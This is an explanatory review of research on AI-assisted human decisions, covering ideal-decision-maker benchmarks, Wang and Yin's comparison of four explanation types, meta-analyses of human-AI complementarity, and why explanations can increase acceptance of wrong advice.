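The main objection to comparing people with an ideal decision-maker is that researchers may not know the probabilities and payoffs that define one. So far, every mistake has counted equally. Suppose that in all 30 disagreements about mature students, the AI predicts that the applicant will drop out and the officer predicts that they will finish. If the officers keep their answers, the college admits 10 students who drop out. If they follow the AI, it turns away 20 who would have finished. Keeping their answers is better when both mistakes are equally bad, but following the AI is better if admitting a student who drops out is three times as bad as rejecting one who would have finished. Colleges may disagree about that ratio, both with one another and with the applicants they reject.

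The probabilities are also hard to estimate. The example has two distinct groups, but every hotel review is different, and nobody can observe how often an AI is right about one particular review. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper and a lower limit for the benchmark. For the upper limit, they assume the ideal decision-maker knew the recorded outcomes, which would give a score of 70 out of 70 for the officers' disagreements. This brings back the hindsight that the method should avoid. For the lower limit, they group similar cases and check the results on data they had set aside. They use the upper limit for their main results, but reach the same conclusions with the lower one.

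Participants may not know the probabilities, even when researchers do. An officer told only that the AI is right 75% of the time cannot know that it is usually wrong when the officer and the AI disagree about mature students. The best choice on that information is to follow the AI every time, which gives 45 right answers, so it would be unfair to call this officer biased for not reaching 55.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, found that this problem is common. Of the 39 studies they examined that reported flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions, only 10 had given participants enough information to work out the best decision, even in principle. The used-car experiment illustrates the problem. Some participants saw separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, and accepted more advice when these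 agreed. The researchers had made agreement unrelated to whether the advice was correct, but participants got no feedback that could have taught them this. Outside the experiment, agreement might well be a sign that the advice is correct.

Hullman and colleagues reply that experimenters can supply the missing information, because they choose the cases and the payment. They should tell participants how heavily each kind of mistake counts and use the same weights to judge the results. They should also give the relevant probabilities, or enough examples with known outcomes to estimate them. Simulating an ideal participant beforehand shows whether the advice leaves any room for improvement. If the officers had studied past cases showing the AI's record on mature students, 55 would be a fair standard.

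This reply works less well outside the laboratory. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a forecaster who can see how often an AI agrees with them but not how closely its forecasts follow the truth. They ask when some way of using the AI is guaranteed not to make the forecaster worse off, and can make them better off, whatever the AI's true quality within a plausible range. Such a rule exists if the AI's forecasts are at least somewhat related to the truth and its errors don't tend to go in the same direction as the forecaster's. If they do, the condition is

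shared error < AI's link to the truth × share of noise in the person's forecasts

Shared error is the largest plausible covariance between the person's errors and the AI's, and the AI's link to the truth is the smallest plausible covariance between its forecasts and the outcome. If the link is 0.2 and half the variation in the person's forecasts is noise, shared error must stay below 0.1 to guarantee that using the AI helps. For a better forecaster, with 10% noise, it must stay below 0.02. Byun and Wilder found that people's and language models' errors tend to go in the same direction, and that changing the models' instructions reduced this without consistently removing it. An expert who ignores an unfamiliar AI may therefore be acting rationally. Requiring a guarantee is cautious, though, and someone willing to accept some risk for a better average result would use the AI more often.

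Researchers who don't know the exact payoffs can still check how much their conclusions depend on them. For school leavers, following the AI leads to 5 mistakes and overriding it leads to 35, so following is better unless its mistakes are more than seven times as bad as those from overriding. For mature students, the best choice changes once admitting a dropout is more than twice as bad as turning away a future graduate. A researcher could therefore criticise officers with some confidence for overriding the AI on school leavers, but would need to know much more about the college before criticising their decisions on mature students.

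## Comparing four kinds of explanation: the Wang and Yin experiments

Admissions officers who know that their AI is usually wrong when it disagrees with them about mature students can allow for this without an explanation. Explanations would be most useful where nobody already knows when the AI tends to be wrong. By 2021, researchers had tested different kinds of explanation on different tasks, with mixed results, and it was hard to tell whether the explanations or the tasks made the difference. *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) therefore compared four common kinds under the same procedure. Some participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and others predicted whether the main trees in an area of forest were spruce and fir.

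### What each explanation shows

An invented model shows how the four explanations differ. It starts from −3 points, the average defendant's score, then adds or subtracts points for each way a defendant differs from the average. If the total is above zero, it predicts that the defendant will reoffend. Suppose the defendant is a 25-year-old man with six earlier offences who spent five days in jail after his arrest.

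| Feature | Average defendant | This defendant | Points | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier offences | 3 | 6 | 2 more for each offence | +6 |
| Age | 35 | 25 | 0.4 fewer for each year | +4 |
| Sex | 80% are men | Man | 5 more for a man than for a woman | +1 |
| Days in jail | 15 | 5 | 0.1 more for each day | −1 |

His total is −3 + 6 + 4 + 1 − 1 = 7 points. The model turns points into a probability with a standard formula:

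probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−points/10))

Seven points give a probability of 67%, compared with 43% for the average defendant, so the model predicts that he will reoffend. A participant would see this prediction with one of the following explanations.

| Explanation | What the participant would see |
|---|---|
| Feature importance | In this model's predictions, earlier offences have 46% of the influence, age 31%, sex 12% and days in jail 11%. |
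| Feature contribution | Earlier offences +6, age +4, sex +1, days in jail −1. |
| Nearest neighbours | Of the three most similar defendants in the records, two reoffended and one did not. |
| Counterfactual | If he had two earlier offences instead of six, the model would predict that he will not reoffend. |

Feature importance describes the model as a whole. One way to calculate it is to average the size of a feature's contribution across all defendants, ignoring the plus or minus sign. In the example, the averages are 6 points for earlier offences, 4 for age, 1.6 for sex and 1.4 for days in jail, which gives the percentages in the table. Participants see the same chart for every defendant. It shows that age matters, but not that being young raised this man's score.

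*Uncertainty Quantification for Local Model Explanations Without Model Access* (2023) reports averages of this kind for a real model, trained on the COMPAS dataset of American defendants. The number of earlier offences and the defendant's sex had high average importance, race had fairly high importance, and length of stay had less. The estimates for earlier offences and sex were also very uncertain, while the estimate for length of stay was less uncertain. A plain bar chart would not show this uncertainty, so a participant could mistake a rough estimate for an exact one.

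Feature contribution describes a single prediction and shows whether each feature raised or lowered it. Names differ between studies, and *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments, calls it "local feature importance". SHAP, a widely used method for calculating it, adds the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the prediction, and averages these changes over every possible order. In the invented model the order makes no difference, because the points are added together.

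Nearest neighbours are past cases that resemble the current one, so the designer has to decide what counts as similar. In the invented model, ten years of age and two earlier offences are each worth 4 points, so a man of 35 with six offences and a man of 25 with four are equally close to the defendant. If the designer added up the differences in the raw numbers instead, the 25-year-old would be much closer. The participant sees the cases but has to work out which features they share and whether those features influenced the prediction.

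A counterfactual describes a change to the case that would reverse the prediction. There are usually several. The model would also have predicted no further offence if this defendant had been 43 instead of 25. Festor, Birbil and Faisal (2026) distinguish counterfactuals that give a single point, such as two earlier offences, from those that give an interval, such as two or fewer. The interval tells people more about the model, although it still covers only one feature.

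A counterfactual can also show that changing one feature would reverse a prediction, even when that feature's contribution is small. Suppose a second defendant is a man of 30 with four earlier offences and five days in jail. His contributions are +2, +2, +1 and −1, for a total of 1 point. Being a man contributes 1 point for both defendants, because the comparison is with an average group in which most people are men. But if each were a woman with an otherwise identical record, the total would fall by 5 points. That would leave the first defendant with 2 points and the same prediction, but the second with −4 and the opposite prediction. A judge who saw only "sex +1" might dismiss sex as a minor factor in both cases.

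### Three tests of a good explanation

Wang and Yin drew on earlier research to identify three properties of a good explanation. It should improve people's understanding of the model, help them recognise when the model is uncertain, and help them calibrate their trust.

Wang and Yin tested understanding with questions at the end of the experiment. Some were objective, with right and wrong answers, and others asked participants how well they thought they understood the model. An objective question might ask whether the prediction for the first defendant would change if he were ten years older. Someone who had seen the feature contributions could work out that his total would fall from 7 to 3, so the prediction would stay the same. Someone who had seen only the counterfactual about earlier offences would have to guess. The choice of questions can therefore favour one kind of explanation, especially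 if that explanation directly shows the information being tested.

The objective questions are necessary because people are poor judges of their own understanding. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested understanding by asking people to predict a model's output on new cases. It compared five explanation methods and found clear benefits in very few tests. LIME helped people predict the output of models that used data in tables, and a method based on typical examples helped them predict how a change to a case would alter the output. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them.

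To test whether an explanation makes people aware of the model's uncertainty, Wang and Yin used some predictions with high confidence and some with low confidence. Confidence is the probability that the model assigns to its own answer, such as 67% for the first defendant and 52% for the second. If an explanation does make people aware of uncertainty, they should follow the advice more often when confidence is high. This makes sense only if the model's confidence is well calibrated, so that its high-confidence predictions are right more often.

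Three of the explanations contain clues to the model's confidence. For the second defendant, the positive contributions barely outweigh the −3 points he started with, and one fewer earlier offence would reverse the prediction. About half of his nearest neighbours might have reoffended. But the feature importance chart is the same for both defendants, so participants who saw it would have to combine it with the facts of the case to judge how uncertain the prediction was.

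Wang and Yin tested calibrated trust by comparing participants' decisions with the correctness of the model's predictions. They sorted the results into appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust. These categories describe behaviour, so they correspond to what most of the field calls appropriate reliance, over-reliance and under-reliance.

None of the three tests measures decision accuracy. A participant could learn exactly how the model works and still make the same predictions as before. Recognising uncertainty can even make decisions worse. Suppose the AI is right in 15 of 16 high-confidence cases and 10 of 16 low-confidence cases. A participant who follows all the advice gets 25 of the 32 cases right. One who passes the test of uncertainty by noticing the low confidence, but then tosses a coin in those 16 cases, can expect to get 15 + 8 = 23 right.

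Knowing which predictions are uncertain improves accuracy when people can judge those cases better than the AI does. If the participant could judge 12 of the 16 uncertain cases correctly without the AI, relying on their own judgement for those cases would bring the total correct to 27. Someone who knows nothing about forests is unlikely to do better than the AI on the uncertain cases.

The test of calibrated trust comes closest to measuring accuracy, but an explanation can reduce overtrust while increasing undertrust. The coin-tossing participant accepts 4 of the 7 wrong predictions instead of all 7, but also rejects 5 of the 25 correct ones. Wang and Yin state their conclusions in terms of the three properties and do not claim that any explanation made decisions more accurate.

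### The two original experiments

Wang and Yin chose the tasks so that people would feel more knowledgeable about one than the other. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they had more prior knowledge about reoffending than about forest cover. The main experiments had 782 participants for reoffending and 561 for forest cover. In each experiment, a control group saw the AI's predictions without explanations.

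Participants first answered questions about their background, familiarity with the task, technical knowledge and knowledge of algorithms. After a tutorial, they worked through 32 cases in the two-step procedure. They answered the questions about understanding last.

The control group is important because people might follow high-confidence advice more often even without an explanation, since those cases may be easier. For example, people and models are both likely to predict that a defendant with 15 earlier offences will reoffend. An explanation passes the test of uncertainty only if it adds to what participants could see for themselves.

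### Results on the familiar and unfamiliar tasks

The effects differed greatly between the two tasks. In the reoffending task, feature contributions met more of the three tests than the other kinds of explanation did. In the forest cover task, many of the explanations met none of them.

One reason may be that people can compare feature contributions with what they already believe. A participant who sees that six earlier offences raised a defendant's score probably finds this reasonable. If the same display showed that a short stay in jail had determined the prediction, the participant might become suspicious. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) call such beliefs and rules of thumb intuition. They see the way people reconcile intuition with an AI's information as an important influence on reliance.

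A participant in the forest experiment has much less knowledge to compare with the explanation. Suppose the explanation shows that an area's elevation made spruce and fir more likely and that its distance from water made them less likely. Someone who doesn't know where these trees grow can't tell whether either reason is sensible.

This does not fully account for the result, because an explanation could have helped participants understand the model even if they knew nothing about trees. They needed to learn how the model worked, not judge whether it was right, and anyone can read on a chart that elevation has the most influence. Perhaps participants found such facts harder to remember when they didn't fit anything they already knew, since the questions came only after all 32 cases. They may also have paid less attention to explanations they couldn't use. The experiments did not separate these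 possibilities.

*Are Explanations Helpful?* reports that counterfactuals did not seem to improve calibrated trust, even on the reoffending task. This was disappointing because many researchers consider counterfactuals similar to the way people explain decisions. A bank employee, for example, might explain a rejected loan application by saying that a slightly higher income would have been enough. Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested six styles of explanation in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*. They note that studies still have conflicting findings about the benefits of making explanations contrastive (comparing what happened with an alternative) or selective (giving only some of the reasons).

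The invented defendant suggests why a counterfactual might not help people judge the advice. The model would have made the opposite prediction if he had had two earlier offences, and that is true whether or not he reoffends. The counterfactual describes the model, but participants need evidence about the man. It can still show how close the prediction was to being reversed, but only to people who realise that a small change means low confidence and who can judge what counts as small. A change of four offences may seem small to one person and large to another.

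Counterfactuals may work better when they explain the confidence directly. For the first defendant, such an explanation could be that the model's confidence would fall from 67% to 57% if he had four earlier offences instead of six. *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (2023) tested explanations of this kind with data on incomes and human resources. People who saw them understood and trusted the model more than people who did not. Understanding did not differ significantly between those who saw examples and those who saw a chart.

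This result is more favourable than Wang and Yin's, but it is an increase in trust, which is an improvement only if people had trusted the model too little. Wang and Yin examined whether trust matched the model's performance. The same explanation could produce both results. People who understand why a model is 67% confident might follow its advice more often without getting better at noticing when it is wrong.

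Wang and Yin suggest that designers may need to choose the right explanation for each purpose. Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai reached a similar view in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?* after comparing SHAP and counterfactual explanations on a task of predicting reoffending. A defendant who wants to know what counted against him needs different information from a judge who wants to know whether to believe the prediction.

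### A third experiment with a more complex model

In 2022, Wang and Yin published a longer study, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, which added a third experiment and a more complex model. All four kinds of explanation are model-agnostic, meaning they do not depend on a particular type of model, so researchers can change the model and keep the kind of explanation the same.

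Feature contributions could be misleading when a model is complex, because the effect of one feature may depend on another. Suppose a model treats youth and a long criminal record as much more serious together than separately, and gives the following probabilities of reoffending.

| | Few earlier offences | Many earlier offences |
|---|---|---|
| Older defendant | 30% | 40% |
| Young defendant | 40% | 80% |

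SHAP could explain the 80% for a young man with many offences by starting from the 30% for the older defendant with few. If it adds the offences first, they raise the probability by 10 points and youth then raises it by 40. If it adds youth first, youth raises it by 10 points and the offences then raise it by 40. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives each feature 25 points, so the participant sees 30 + 25 + 25 = 80.

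The sum is correct for this defendant, but it doesn't reliably show what the model would predict for others. A participant considering an older man with the same record would subtract the 25 points for youth, arrive at 55%, and expect the model to predict another offence. The model actually gives that man 40% and predicts no further offence. A counterfactual would have shown the participant that changing only the defendant's age reverses the prediction. In principle, counterfactuals therefore have an advantage over feature contributions when features interact.

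This theoretical advantage did not change the main result. On the task that people knew more about, feature contributions again met more of the tests, even with the complex model. This suggests that the earlier finding did not depend on using a model simple enough for feature contributions to describe fully. Participants may have used the explanation mainly to judge the current case, for which the contributions still add up, rather than to imagine other cases. They may still not have understood how the features interacted. They could have learned which features mattered most, and in which direction, without noticing that youth counted for more when the record was long.

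The third experiment also makes it less likely that feature contributions succeeded by luck. Four explanations, three tests and two tasks give 24 comparisons with a control group. If each comparison had a 5% chance of a false positive, about one would look successful even if no explanation had any effect. A similar pattern in another randomised experiment is better evidence than one more significant result in the same data.

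### How far the results apply

The failures on the forest task are less certain than the success on reoffending, partly because fewer people took part in the forest experiment. If participants were divided equally among the four explanations and the control, each group had about 156 people in the reoffending experiment and about 112 in the forest experiment. If the rate at which people follow advice has a standard deviation of 26 percentage points, as the switching rate did in Spillner and colleagues' experiment, the difference between two groups has a margin of error of 5.8 points in the reoffending experiment and 6.8 in the forest experiment. A measured difference of 6.3 points would therefore be statistically significant in the reoffending experiment but not in the forest experiment.

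Wang and Yin based their conclusion that the effects were "largely different" on more than one such comparison, and sample size is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. But an explanation that failed a test in the forest cover experiment may still have had an effect too small to detect.

The experiments also measured how much people thought they knew. The 83% in the pilot study compared their knowledge of two subjects, and someone can know more about crime than about trees while knowing little about either. Most people have heard about repeat offenders in the news, but they rarely find out which defendants did not reoffend. Their beliefs may be strong enough to make an explanation seem right or wrong but not accurate enough to help them identify bad advice. The results may not apply to judges and foresters, who have training and experience that the public lacks.

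Expertise can change what people look for in an explanation. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the model) from its alignment (how well it matches expert knowledge). The researchers created lay and expert groups for one task, telling male from female monarch butterflies. For another task, on pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), they used groups that already differed in expertise. They counted people as experts only if they had classified all four examples correctly on their own.

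Laypeople's trust tended to follow faithfulness, while experts' trust followed alignment, though only the experts' results were all significant. An expert might therefore distrust a faithful explanation because it reveals that the model uses an unfamiliar feature, even if that feature is a good predictor. Participants who merely feel knowledgeable could do the same, but with less reliable knowledge. On the reoffending task, they might have preferred explanations that matched their beliefs about criminals.

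The tasks also differed in ways other than familiarity. Reoffending depends on what a person does over the next two years, whereas the vegetation in the other task already exists. People may have moral objections to predicting someone's behaviour from his age or sex, but not to predicting vegetation from elevation. They may also be more willing to overrule a computer's prediction about a person than one about vegetation. Any of these differences could affect how people use an explanation, and two tasks are too few to determine which of them mattered.

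A better test could form groups the way the butterfly study did. Researchers could teach half of the participants where spruce and fir grow, check what they had learned, and then give everyone the same areas, AI and explanations. If feature contributions helped only those who had taken the lesson, knowledge would be the likely cause. If they helped neither half, something else would have to account for the difference between the crime and forest results.

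## Whether explanations make decisions more accurate

Wang and Yin tested whether explanations helped people understand a model, notice its uncertainty and calibrate their trust. Whether explanations also lead to more correct decisions depends on what researchers compare. In the earlier example, admissions officers judged 65% of files correctly on their own, 73% with AI advice and 75% with advice and explanations. The AI alone was also right 75% of the time.

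| Explained advice compared with | Difference | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| The officers alone | 10 points | Whether the system as a whole helps the officers |
| The AI alone | 0 points | Whether the officers add anything to the AI |
| Advice without explanations | 2 points | Whether the explanations help |

Only the last comparison isolates the effect of the explanations. The 10-point gain overstates that effect because 8 of the points came from the advice.

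Even with explanations, the officers only match the AI's accuracy, so they fall just short of complementary performance (deciding better with the AI than either would alone). The gain over officers working alone may matter more if the law requires a human decision or if officers prevent a few very serious mistakes.

### What the pooled experiments show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports differences in performance as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction for sample size. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5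 is a difference of 5 points.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, decide which to include and extract the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. A second AI, from another company, rechecked samples of 30 and agreed with 90% of the decisions about abstracts and 83% of those about full papers.

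| | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Experiments | 106 | 451 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The figures are values of g with 95% confidence intervals. In both meta-analyses, people did better with AI than without it, but on average they did not achieve complementary performance. The last figure for 2026 comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers who study generative AI don't measure how well it performs alone. In both meta-analyses, smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone. Some small experiments with disappointing results may not have been published, in which case the true gain is smaller than the reported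 one.

The 2024 average combines two different situations. When people were more accurate than the AI, people working with the AI did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, people working with it did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54), though much better than people alone (g = 0.74). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) in which the AI was right 73% of the time on every task. People judged 55% of hotel reviews correctly alone and 69% with the AI, which was still less accurate than the AI alone. They classified 81% of bird photographs correctly alone and 90% with the AI, which was more accurate than either alone.

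Much of this pattern could appear even if people were no better at judging advice about birds. Suppose their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's and, in both tasks, they switch to the AI's answer in 50% of the cases where only the AI is right and 20% of the cases where only they are right.

| | Hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Both right at first | 40% | 59% |
| Only the person right, and keeps the answer | 12% of 15% | 17% of 22% |
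| Only the AI right, and the person switches | 16% of 33% | 7% of 14% |
| Final accuracy, before rounding the parts | 68% | 84% |

The same behaviour leaves people less accurate than the AI on reviews, but more accurate on birds than either the AI or people working alone. Actual accuracy on birds was 90%, so people may also have been better at judging the AI's advice there. Still, an experimenter can make complementary performance more likely just by choosing an AI that is slightly worse than the participants.

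The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between systems with and without explanations, and they suggest that researchers might give explanations less attention. The evidence doesn't fully support that suggestion, because the analysis grouped results from experiments that also differed in task, AI and participants, and so could easily have missed a small benefit.

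In the 2026 meta-analysis, by contrast, people's gain over working alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002), although *AutoAnalysis* does not state how much larger. The researchers ran many exploratory tests, including this one, and did not correct for the number of tests. The result also does not show that explanations caused the larger gain, because people would have gained more anyway if the systems that gave explanations were more accurate.

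In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Schemmer and colleagues found that people who received AI advice with explanations did better than people working alone. But they found no effect of the explanations when they compared explained advice with advice alone.

### Adding an explanation to the advice

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people to receive the same advice with or without an explanation. In an early experiment, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to predict other people's incomes and tested both confidence scores and explanations. According to *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), participants followed the AI more often when its confidence score was higher, but the scores did not make their decisions measurably more accurate.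 People who see a low score can tell that the AI may be wrong, but to correct it they also need to know the right answer.

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, cite the same experiment as evidence that explanations can make performance worse.

In a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, people working with an AI about as accurate as they were made more accurate decisions than either did alone, but explanations added no significant gain. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) reports that Bansal and colleagues found explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct. When a person and an AI are equally accurate, explanations that increase acceptance of correct and wrong advice at the same rate leave accuracy unchanged.

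Alufaisan and colleagues' own experiment, published in 2021, had 300 participants. Half predicted from census data whether someone had a high income, and half predicted whether a defendant would reoffend. In each half, 50 people had no AI, 50 saw the AI's prediction, and 50 saw the prediction with an explanation. The explanation was a rule whose conditions were enough to determine the AI's prediction, such as "if the defendant is under 25 and has more than three earlier offences, he will reoffend". Everyone judged 50 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

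The AI correctly predicted 84% of the incomes and 69% of the reoffending outcomes. Both groups with advice predicted incomes more accurately than the group without it, but they did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.28). None of the groups differed significantly in accuracy on reoffending. People without advice were right for about 64% of the defendants, so always following the AI's advice would have raised their accuracy by only about 5 percentage points.

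Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without the group that received unexplained advice, they could have concluded that explanations improved the decisions about income. Explanations also did not help people outperform the AI. Ten of the 100 people who saw only its predictions were more accurate than the AI on the same cases, compared with 4 of the 100 who also saw explanations.

Ibrahim and colleagues used a finer measure in 2023. They asked 559 people to rate defendants' risk of reoffending from 0 to 10 and treated each rating as a probability. Each participant judged 30 defendants and received an average score:

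prediction score = average of 1 − (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant reoffended and 0 if not. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.91 for a defendant who reoffends and 0.51 for one who does not. The model alone scored 0.80. The researchers also calculated by what proportion each kind of help narrowed the gap between people without AI and the model.

| What people saw | Prediction score | Share of the gap closed |
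|---|---|---|
| The model's risk score only | 0.76 | 56% |
| Risk score and all feature contributions | 0.76 | 54% |
| Risk score and the strongest contribution in each direction | 0.75 | 47% |
| Risk score and counterfactuals that could change any feature | 0.75 | 45% |
| Risk score and counterfactuals that could change three features | 0.74 | 38% |

No type of explanation made people significantly more accurate than the risk score alone did, and every group did worse than the model. The figures in the table imply that people without AI scored about 0.71, less than the 0.75 they would have scored by rating every defendant 5 out of 10. They may have ranked the defendants sensibly but given ratings that were too extreme. Either way, they were poorly equipped to check the model's reasons.

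When the model rated a defendant who did not reoffend as high risk, or one who did as low risk, people who saw counterfactual explanations that could change any feature made better forecasts than people who saw only the risk score (p < 0.05). Their overall score was no higher, so the explanations did not help, and may have hurt slightly, when the model was right.

Cau and Spano's more recent experiment offers similarly weak evidence. They divided 288 people into six groups. One group had no AI, one received only the AI's advice, and the other four each received advice with a different kind of explanation. Each person decided on eight loan applications. Participants read that the AI was 83% accurate, but it was right about only five of the eight applications. In the planned analysis, explanations that showed feature contributions did not make people's decisions more accurate.

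Cau and Spano state in their abstract that counterfactual explanations made decisions more accurate, but the result behind that claim (p = 0.015) missed their own threshold of 0.01. Direct comparisons between the groups found no significant differences. In an analysis they added afterwards, counterfactuals appeared to help people when the AI was wrong and to make almost no difference when it was right. Each person saw only three wrong recommendations, so this finding needs a larger test.

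### When examples help and when they mislead

Nguyen and colleagues tested explanations of an AI that labels photographs. Their 320 participants judged whether each label was correct. Everyone saw the AI's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, and others also saw nearest neighbours, which were three similar photographs from the category the AI had predicted. Half of the participants judged photographs from ImageNet, a large collection showing animals and everyday objects, and half judged photographs of 120 dog breeds.

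| Photographs | Confidence only | GradCAM heatmap | Extremal Perturbation heatmap | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 72.4% | 72.6% | 73.9% | 76.1% |
| Dog breeds | 61.7% | 60.6% | 56.7% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people shown nearest neighbours were significantly more accurate than those shown GradCAM heatmaps. On dog images, people shown either nearest neighbours or Extremal Perturbation heatmaps were significantly less accurate than those shown only the confidence score.

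These results depend heavily on which photographs the researchers chose. A third were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered almost invisibly to make the AI mislabel them. Another third were ordinary photographs that the AI had mislabelled. The AI was wrong about two-thirds of the set, so someone who rejected every label would have been correct about 67% of the time, more often than any group that judged dogs.

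Nguyen and colleagues also calculated accuracy for ordinary photographs alone, weighted by how often easy and hard ones occur in the original collections. This reversed the result for dogs. People shown nearest neighbours were right 82.9% of the time, more often than any other group and slightly more often than a rule that accepts a label whenever the AI's confidence is above a certain level (81.1%).

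Nearest-neighbour explanations can mislead because the examples come from the category that the AI predicted. If the AI labels a bee-eater as a lorikeet, the participant sees three lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacks, and the mistake is obvious. But if the AI confuses two similar dog breeds, the three dogs look like a good match to anyone who can't tell the breeds apart, so the explanation seems to confirm the wrong label.

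Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2022), in *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, also found that the effect of explanations varied from case to case. Their 501 participants decided whether to pick mushrooms, where a mistake could be fatal in real life. The researchers compared heatmaps, nearest neighbours and a display of the visual concepts the AI had detected. Nearest neighbours improved decisions the most overall. Explanations worked best for mushrooms where they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong classification or trust a correct one.

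*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* shows that examples can change people's decisions without improving overall accuracy. In this 2024 experiment, 274 people identified birds in 12 photographs, using a reference picture of each species. They answered first, then saw advice that was right for 7 of the 12. The switching gap in the table is calculated from the group averages.

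| | No explanation | Highlighted features | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers correct | 59.7% | 61.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% |
| Final answers correct | 66.9% | 65.5% | 65.4% | 63.4% |
| RAIR | 41.1% | 33.1% | 49.0% | 50.4% |
| RSR | 88.8% | 83.7% | 79.3% | 72.7% |
| Switching gap | 30 points | 17 points | 28 points | 23 points |

People who saw examples corrected more of their mistakes than people without explanations, but they also gave up more correct answers. Their accuracy rose by 7.3 points, compared with 7.2 points without explanations. The experiment established the increase in abandoned correct answers (lower RSR), but not the increase in corrected mistakes (higher RAIR).

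All four groups achieved complementary performance on average, meaning their final answers were more accurate than both their first answers and the AI. Explanations were therefore not necessary to achieve it. But the group averages overstate the result because they combine people of different ability. When the researchers separated participants who were at least as accurate as the AI from those who were not, only the more accurate participants who saw no explanations beat both their own first answers and the AI, and the evidence for that was weak.

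### Why the experiments disagree

The AI's accuracy could explain some of the conflict. The table applies the earlier rule for yes-or-no decisions to an explanation that makes people 20 percentage points more likely to switch to the AI's answer, whether that answer is right or wrong.

| | People alone | AI alone | Effect of the same explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabrera and colleagues' hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 3.6 points more accurate |
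| Alufaisan and colleagues' defendants | 64% | 69% | 1 point more accurate |
| An AI slightly worse than people | 60% | 58% | 0.4 points less accurate |

This may partly explain why Lai and Tan found a benefit from explaining advice about hotel reviews, where their AI was far more accurate than people.

Studies also differ in what they compare explanations with. Chen and colleagues found that explanations with examples improved accuracy on an income task compared with no AI at all, but only when the AI was right. Other studies gave their control groups advice, but not always with the AI's confidence. Nguyen and colleagues showed the confidence to everyone, and Cau and Spano showed it to everyone who received advice, but Alufaisan and colleagues gave their control group only the prediction. If an explanation helps mainly by hinting at how sure the AI is, it will add little for people who can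 already see a confidence score.

Alufaisan and colleagues suggested that explanations may improve accuracy only when people can grasp the material intuitively. Explanations had helped in earlier experiments that used photographs of food or the text of hotel reviews, but not in those that used tables of facts about defendants, borrowers, houses or incomes. The experiments in which explanations helped had also used simple choices between two answers. Alufaisan and colleagues used such choices too and found no benefit, so they concluded that simplicity did not explain the earlier successes.

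Wang and Yin's better results on the more familiar of their two tasks fit this suggestion. However, the photographs of dogs show that an intuitive format isn't enough, because people who can easily compare two pictures still need to know the breeds to tell which differences matter.

Some of the disagreement may be due to chance, because most of these experiments were too small to detect a modest benefit. Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment had 50 people in each group and a standard deviation of 10 points, which gives the difference between two groups a margin of error of about 4 points. The margin is about 7 points in Cau and Spano's experiment, where 48 people in each group made eight decisions each. The admissions officers gained 2 points from explanations. Researchers would need almost 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size, even with a standard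 deviation of only 10 points.

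## Why explanations lead people to accept wrong advice, and when they help people catch it

Explanations rarely made decisions more accurate than advice alone did, and in several experiments they led people to accept more wrong advice. Researchers have proposed at least six causes, and the remedy depends on the cause. Clearer explanations might help if people skip explanations that take too long to check, but they won't help if people trust an AI just because it explains itself.

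### Explanations as a sign of competence

People may treat the presence of an explanation as evidence that the AI is competent, whatever the explanation contains. A recruiter who sees a list of reasons beside every recommendation might trust the system more without reading them. Eiband and colleagues tested this in 2019 with "placebic" explanations, which contained no information about how the AI worked. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl write in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* that people could trust the AI about as much with these as with real explanations.

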